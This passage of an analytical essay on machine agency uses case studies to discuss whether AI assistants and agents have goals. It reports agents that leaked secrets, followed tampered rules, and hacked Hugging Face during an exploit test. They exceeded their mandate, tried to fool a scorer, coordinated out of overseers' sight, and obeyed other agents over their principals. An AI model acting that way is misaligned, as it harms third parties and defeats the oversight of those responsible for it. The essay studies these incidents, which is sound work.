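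Sensitivity to wording is harder to dismiss. Jarvis refused when a researcher asked directly for a private number, but revealed it when the researcher asked for the email that contained it. If a system protects a secret when asked one way and gives it away when asked another, it is hard to say that it has the goal of protecting the secret. But a careless clerk might make the same mistake, so one episode doesn't prove that language models are a special case.

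These failures come in degrees. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) argues that researchers can measure how much an agent's identity degrades, and that this matters because planning and carrying out tasks depend on that identity. A coding agent that took on another identity halfway through a job would probably do it badly. By that standard, the assistants had a weak and uneven identity rather than none.

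### "Agentic" and "agentive" systems

Xing, Deng and Hou (2026), in *Critique of Agent Model*, would say the problem is where these structures are. They call a system "agentic" if its competence comes from workflows that engineers have built around it, and "agentive" if it has its own internal structures for goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. They argue that only agentive systems have genuine agency, and outline an architecture for one.

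The assistants got most of their goals from people's messages and the checklist. The proposed architecture would break large goals into smaller ones. The assistants could already do some of this, as when Ash tried one tool after another to delete an email, but they rarely set themselves a larger project.

The assistants' identities were stored in text files. An owner chose the assistant's name and personality when first starting it, and the assistant could revise both later. Xing and colleagues want an identity that evolves within the system. Ash did edit its own identity files, but an impostor's instructions could change them just as easily.

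Decision-making was the most internal of the five. Mira worked out why a download had failed without following steps written by an engineer, so "engineered workflows" describes that success poorly. Xing and colleagues would add a separately trained model of the world so the system could simulate the results of an action before taking it. That might have shown Ash that a reset wouldn't remove the message from the provider's server.

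The assistants regulated themselves poorly. A timer in the scaffold woke them, and Ash had no way to mute people when it tried to stop answering them. It did sometimes judge when a job was finished, as in the easier file-watching test. In the proposed architecture, a learned component called a configurator would handle self-regulation.

The assistants differ most from an agentive system in how they learn. In a passage quoted by the Canadian education writer Stephen Downes (2026), the paper describes a system that updates its own parameters from both real and simulated experience. The assistants' models stayed fixed. After Doug's warning, Mira wrote that it would stop carrying out such requests from that researcher, but it would retain the lesson in later sessions only if the lesson was saved in a file.

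On most of the five dimensions, then, the assistants were agentic rather than agentive.

### Whether a scaffold can be part of an agent

People also depend on things outside themselves. A doctor relies on patient notes, a pilot on checklists, and almost everyone on a calendar and an employer who tells them what needs doing. Even a person's sense of self comes partly from outside. *Autoreflection* cites a tradition in developmental psychology, dating back to Lev Vygotsky, that holds that children come to think of themselves as an "I" because others name them, speak to them and hold them responsible. A definition of agency that excluded anything relying on external support would exclude most people.

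Xing and colleagues could reply that a pilot who loses her checklist still knows who she is and wants to land the plane. If Ash loses its files, it is just a general-purpose model that has no record of its name, its owner or its job. This difference is large, but it is one of degree. A person with severe amnesia may also depend on written notes to know what she has promised to do, and she is still an agent. The model without its files also keeps its skills and trained habits.

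What counts as "internal" depends on where we draw the system's boundary, a point Abel and colleagues made about a blind man's stick. If we draw it around the model's weights, nearly everything that distinguishes Ash from Flux is external scaffolding. If we also include the files and the timer, Ash's identity is internal and Ash learns whenever it edits its notes. The machine is the same in both cases, so where we draw the boundary can't explain why one system has genuine agency and another doesn't.

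What controls the system may be a better guide than what is inside it. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) describe a common view that the parts of a living thing work together to give it causal power over itself, but their own account focuses on hierarchy and control. Applied to a scaffold, their account suggests counting a file as part of an assistant if the assistant regularly acts on it, keeps it up to date and can detect when someone else has changed it.

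OpenClaw's files clearly meet the first of these requirements, since the model reads most of them at every turn, and they partly meet the second. They fail the third. One researcher persuaded Ash to store a link to rules that the researcher could edit, and Ash followed the later edits and removed people from the chat server as a result. A pilot could check a strange new line in her checklist against her memory, but Ash had little to check the edited rules against in a new session.

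So a scaffold can be part of an agent, but OpenClaw's was only loosely part of Ash. Better protection for the files would make the scaffold more firmly part of Ash without moving anything into the model's weights. Storing goals and identity in the weights would make them harder for an impostor to alter, but also harder for the owner to inspect and correct.

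## The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face's computers, although nobody had asked them to. They clearly exercised far more autonomy than OpenAI had granted them, but it is harder to establish what goal they were pursuing and whether it was their own.

### Six days in July

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data proving it had got in. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

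OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could find it, and they began to reply. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, prepared that report after six days at OpenAI.

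Within hours, the agents found a way to work out the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they concluded that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. They spent the next few days trying to fool it. On 11 July hundreds of them turned to Hugging Face, ran code on its servers and copied some private data. Many stopped running early the next day, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents a week later, which led to the first of that summer's pauses.

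OpenAI's version of the test did not use the scorer the agents expected. It checked only the flag, so the flags they already had would have passed. This makes the attack a good illustration of Dennett's intentional stance. Someone who knew only how OpenAI's scoring worked would have had no reason to expect the agents to keep going. Their behaviour makes sense if they wanted a passing score and wrongly believed that their flags would fail.

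### What they wanted from Hugging Face

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. METR later concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked. Its investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and found that most of the 100 had several reasons.

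| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. The two accounts therefore differ mostly in emphasis.

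METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. It relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse the records, and found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. A model's stated reasons may also differ from what drives its behaviour, as Shkolnikov's number-choosing experiment showed. But here the agents wrote down their reasons before they acted, and their days of work on fooling the scorer are consistent with those reasons.

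### The assigned goal by forbidden means

On one reading, the agents were simply trying too hard to do what OpenAI had asked. The best evidence for this is that agents that could do their task in the permitted way mostly did not look for another way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

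However, OpenAI had asked the agents to break into a program through a specified weakness, and it used the score only to measure whether they could. The instructions made the restriction clear. The agents discussed it at length, and one wrote that the user had authorised an attack on the target server but not on Hugging Face. If an agent knows the difference between the task and the score and pursues the score anyway, it has replaced the assigned goal with a closely related one.

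### A goal acquired in training

That replacement may have originated in training. OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to the research model and found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had become more common as the run went on. One agent that had to recreate a software library obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication also rose sharply. OpenAI thinks they came from other training that taught agents to collaborate.

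The agents had behaved like this on very different tasks. In May, an agent that needed a missing protein database file left a note asking other agents for it. When OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in July and erased the first message board, agents made another. Pursuing a goal across different tasks and finding another way when the first is blocked are two of the signs that the goal comes from the model and not just from its prompt.

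Other evidence counts against a deeply held goal. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and scaffold it gives its customers' agents, and the tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than a hundredth of its earlier level. Some agents in July also read the message board, judged the attack unethical and left, even though most agents ran on the same model. Such refusals would be hard to explain if training had given the model a fixed aim of getting a passing score by any means.

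Training may instead have taught the agents a habit, such as searching for hidden files whenever a task stalls, without leading them to represent the score as worth having. Researchers could test this by giving agents impossible tasks and convincing them that nobody would score the results. Agents that wanted a good score should then have less reason to probe, while agents with only a habit should probe as before.

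METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to check whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. OpenAI's figures show only that the misbehaviour increased during training. A better test would be to train a second model in the same way but without rewarding the cheating, then compare the two.

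### A new goal formed on the message board

Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and looked for whatever might be useful to the "collective". One wrote that it had diverged from its original challenge to work for the swarm. Several agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, so that others could learn from them. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do this.

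It takes very little concern for others to explain these sacrifices, though. Suppose an agent has a chance $p$ of passing, and an experiment that ends its run would raise the chances of $n$ other agents by $d$ each. If it gives another agent's success a weight $w$ compared with its own, it should volunteer when

$$w\,n\,d > p$$

If an agent has a 2% chance of passing and can raise the chances of 300 others by 0.1 percentage points each, a weight of about one-fifteenth is enough. Many volunteers thought their own chances were close to zero because they had already seen the flag and expected the scorer to disqualify them. The agent that first proposed a series of these experiments had more to lose, and it cancelled its own just before submitting its work because it judged the risk to its score too great.

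Obedience may also explain what looks like a new goal. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems would be harmful. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. An agent trained to cooperate may treat another agent's message as an instruction, or it may keep playing a hacker on a team because the messages around it suggest that role.

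The evidence best supports a combination of these readings. Training probably made the agents more inclined to seek a passing score by any available means, and the impossible tasks gave them a reason to do so. Messages from other agents then led some of them to do work that no longer helped their own scores. Only this last step involved anything like a new goal, and even then the group was pursuing a goal that most of its members already had.

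### Counting forbidden actions

In a separate test with safeguards off, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. They occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be from about 4% to 14%.

The 19 forbidden actions were also clustered in 10 of the 122 runs. If they had been spread at random, about 18 runs would have contained at least one. One forbidden action may have led to another in the same run, or a few tasks may have been especially likely to prompt them.

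A count like this measures how often agents used more autonomy than they were granted. It is weak evidence about agency, because the same forbidden action can have very different causes. One program might contact an outside website because a manual contained the link, while another might do it after failing at its task and deciding to look for the answer, and each would add one to the total. A system that pursued a stable goal and respected its limits would add nothing, however much agency it had. To learn about goals, researchers would need to change whether going online helps, for example by putting the missing information inside the test environment, and see whether agents go online less often.

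The share of agents that joined the attack also depends on which agents are counted. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board around the time of the attack took part. But OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were no more than about 7% of the total. The 7% figure better shows how often an agent in that evaluation ended up in the attack, and the 90% figure what agents did once they were among others attacking.

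### Exceeding a mandate

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* calls an agent autonomous only when nobody holds a mandate over it. A mandate is an authorisation that says what the agent may do on someone's behalf, and that person can revoke it. An agent under a mandate is delegated. Neither how long the agent works alone nor where its goals came from affects the classification. By this definition, a game-playing program that trains against itself is autonomous, and a coding agent working for a developer is delegated.

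The agents that attacked Hugging Face therefore remained delegated. OpenAI had authorised them to attempt the ExploitGym tasks and kept the right to withdraw that authorisation. They exceeded their mandate, but this didn't end the delegation, just as a clerk who may spend $2,000 and spends $5,000 still has an employer.

One could object that OpenAI's authority had little effect between 8 and 19 July, because the people in charge didn't know what was happening. During that time the agents also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. Even if they had been able to prevent OpenAI from shutting them down, they would still have counted as delegated as long as someone was entitled to revoke their authority, because the paper treats the power to stop an agent as a matter of ownership, separate from the mandate. Conversely, a company could make an agent autonomous by giving up its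 mandate and leaving the software running unchanged. The definition helps establish who should answer for an agent, but it is a poor guide to how much control anyone has over it.

The agents behaved as if the message board could grant authority. They used it to ask for consent, waited for permission and sometimes obeyed vetoes. In one case an agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. The paper allows for chains of delegation, in which the agent assigning a subtask may not be the ultimate principal. But OpenAI hadn't authorised any of these agents to direct the others, so an assignment from one gave another no authority to act.

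The paper also claims that a system can "lose agency" if its behaviour drifts outside what it was authorised to do. That is hard to accept here, because the agents pursued an aim for days and changed approach when methods failed, even though they had no authority for what they did. The paper is mainly concerned with personal assistants that should stay answerable to their users. For that purpose it is reasonable to treat unauthorised behaviour as a failure, but it can still be the behaviour of an agent.

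### Whether the group was an agent

A company can have a policy that most of its employees would have voted against, and can keep it after they have all left. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. They say an agent needs representations of how things are, motivations about how things should be, and the capacity to act on both. A group must also keep its judgements reasonably consistent, which is difficult.

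Suppose three agents with the same task agree to attack Hugging Face only if the task is impossible and Hugging Face has useful information.

| | Is the task impossible? | Is the information useful? | Should we attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second agent | Yes | No | No |
| Third agent | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for attacking, and a majority also rejects the attack. To avoid this inconsistency, the group needs a procedure, such as voting only on the reasons and accepting whatever follows. It would then decide to attack even though two of its three members think it shouldn't. Because this can happen, List and Pettit think a group's attitudes can't always be inferred from its members' attitudes.

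Some small teams on the message board came close to having such a procedure. In one team, a shared file vanished and the one agent responsible for it stopped answering. Another agent looked for a precedent, announced a countdown so that others could object, and then replaced the file. The first agent later returned and accepted the change. Elsewhere, an agent that had reservations about sacrificing its own run reasoned that it should "obey collective", which is roughly how a member behaves when a group's decision overrides her own preference.

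The 1,200 agents as a whole were less organised. The most prominent coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, but these were only about 10% of all assignments while it was active. One agent gave others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, then treated the lack of objections as approval. Others ignored requests to pause or interfered with one another's work. OpenAI describes the swarm as "not a perfectly coherent intelligence", which seems to overstate its coherence.

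Agreement among the agents is also weak evidence of a group mind, because nearly all of them were copies of one model and would tend to agree whether or not they formed a group. The division of labour is better evidence, since identical agents took on different jobs and relied on one another's results. Even so, the agents on the message board as a whole were more like a scientific field than a company, because they shared findings and many aims but had no way of deciding anything together.

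It is hard to judge how persistent the group was. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a successor with a larger budget, and the work continued. The attack faded after the agents coordinating it stopped running on 12 July, but so many other agents stopped at the same time that it is unclear whether the attack depended on its coordinators.

List extends the comparison to machines in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He points out that AI systems and organised groups can both be non-human agents with goals, and tentatively argues that either might bear responsibility under certain conditions. On the account he developed with Pettit, a responsible agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options and control which one it takes. Many of the Hugging Face agents wrote that the attack was out of scope or unethical, and some refused to join,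 which suggests that they had a choice. Hattiangadi would deny that writing such a sentence shows any understanding of it.

Even if the agents met these conditions, it is unclear what holding them responsible would achieve. Unlike a company, an agent whose run has ended can't pay compensation or change its rules. The message board had no money, and none of its members would be there the following month.

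### Who people think caused the harm

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, March 2026) reports experiments on how people assign causation when a person and an AI system both contribute to a harm. British and American participants read a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In one version, the user tells it to make money by hacking. In another, the user asks only for money and the AI chooses to hack. In the last, the AI also chooses the goal of making money, in order to gain influence. Between 52 and 56 people read each version and rated the AI and the user from 0 to 100.

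| Who chose what | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the method | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI the method | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose the goal and the method | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Participants treated the AI as the main cause when it chose the method. Their judgement of how causal it was did not change significantly when it also chose the goal. Yet many philosophers think a system needs a goal of its own to be an agent. Participants' judgements seem to depend more on who decided to do the harmful thing than on whose purpose it served.

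Other results also suggest that participants' ratings of causation did not depend only on agency. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, with the AI giving the instructions and a person doing the hacking, participants rated the person as more causal than an AI that had done the same thing. When the story mentioned the developer, participants rated the developer as highly causal and lowered their ratings of the user, but not of the AI.

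The stories also included what the AI had decided and why, so participants didn't have to work out whether it really had goals. And something can cause harm without being an agent, as a storm does when it brings down a power line. A jury might rightly conclude that a program caused a loss without having a view on whether it wanted anything.

The Hugging Face attack most resembles the story in which the user chose the goal and the AI chose the method, so many people would probably see the agents as its main cause. But OpenAI was both the user and the developer. Its staff had seen an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June they traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI also ran the July tests without a monitoring system that it estimates would have alerted its security team more than a day before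 the break-in. The company would be responsible for those decisions whether or not the agents had goals.
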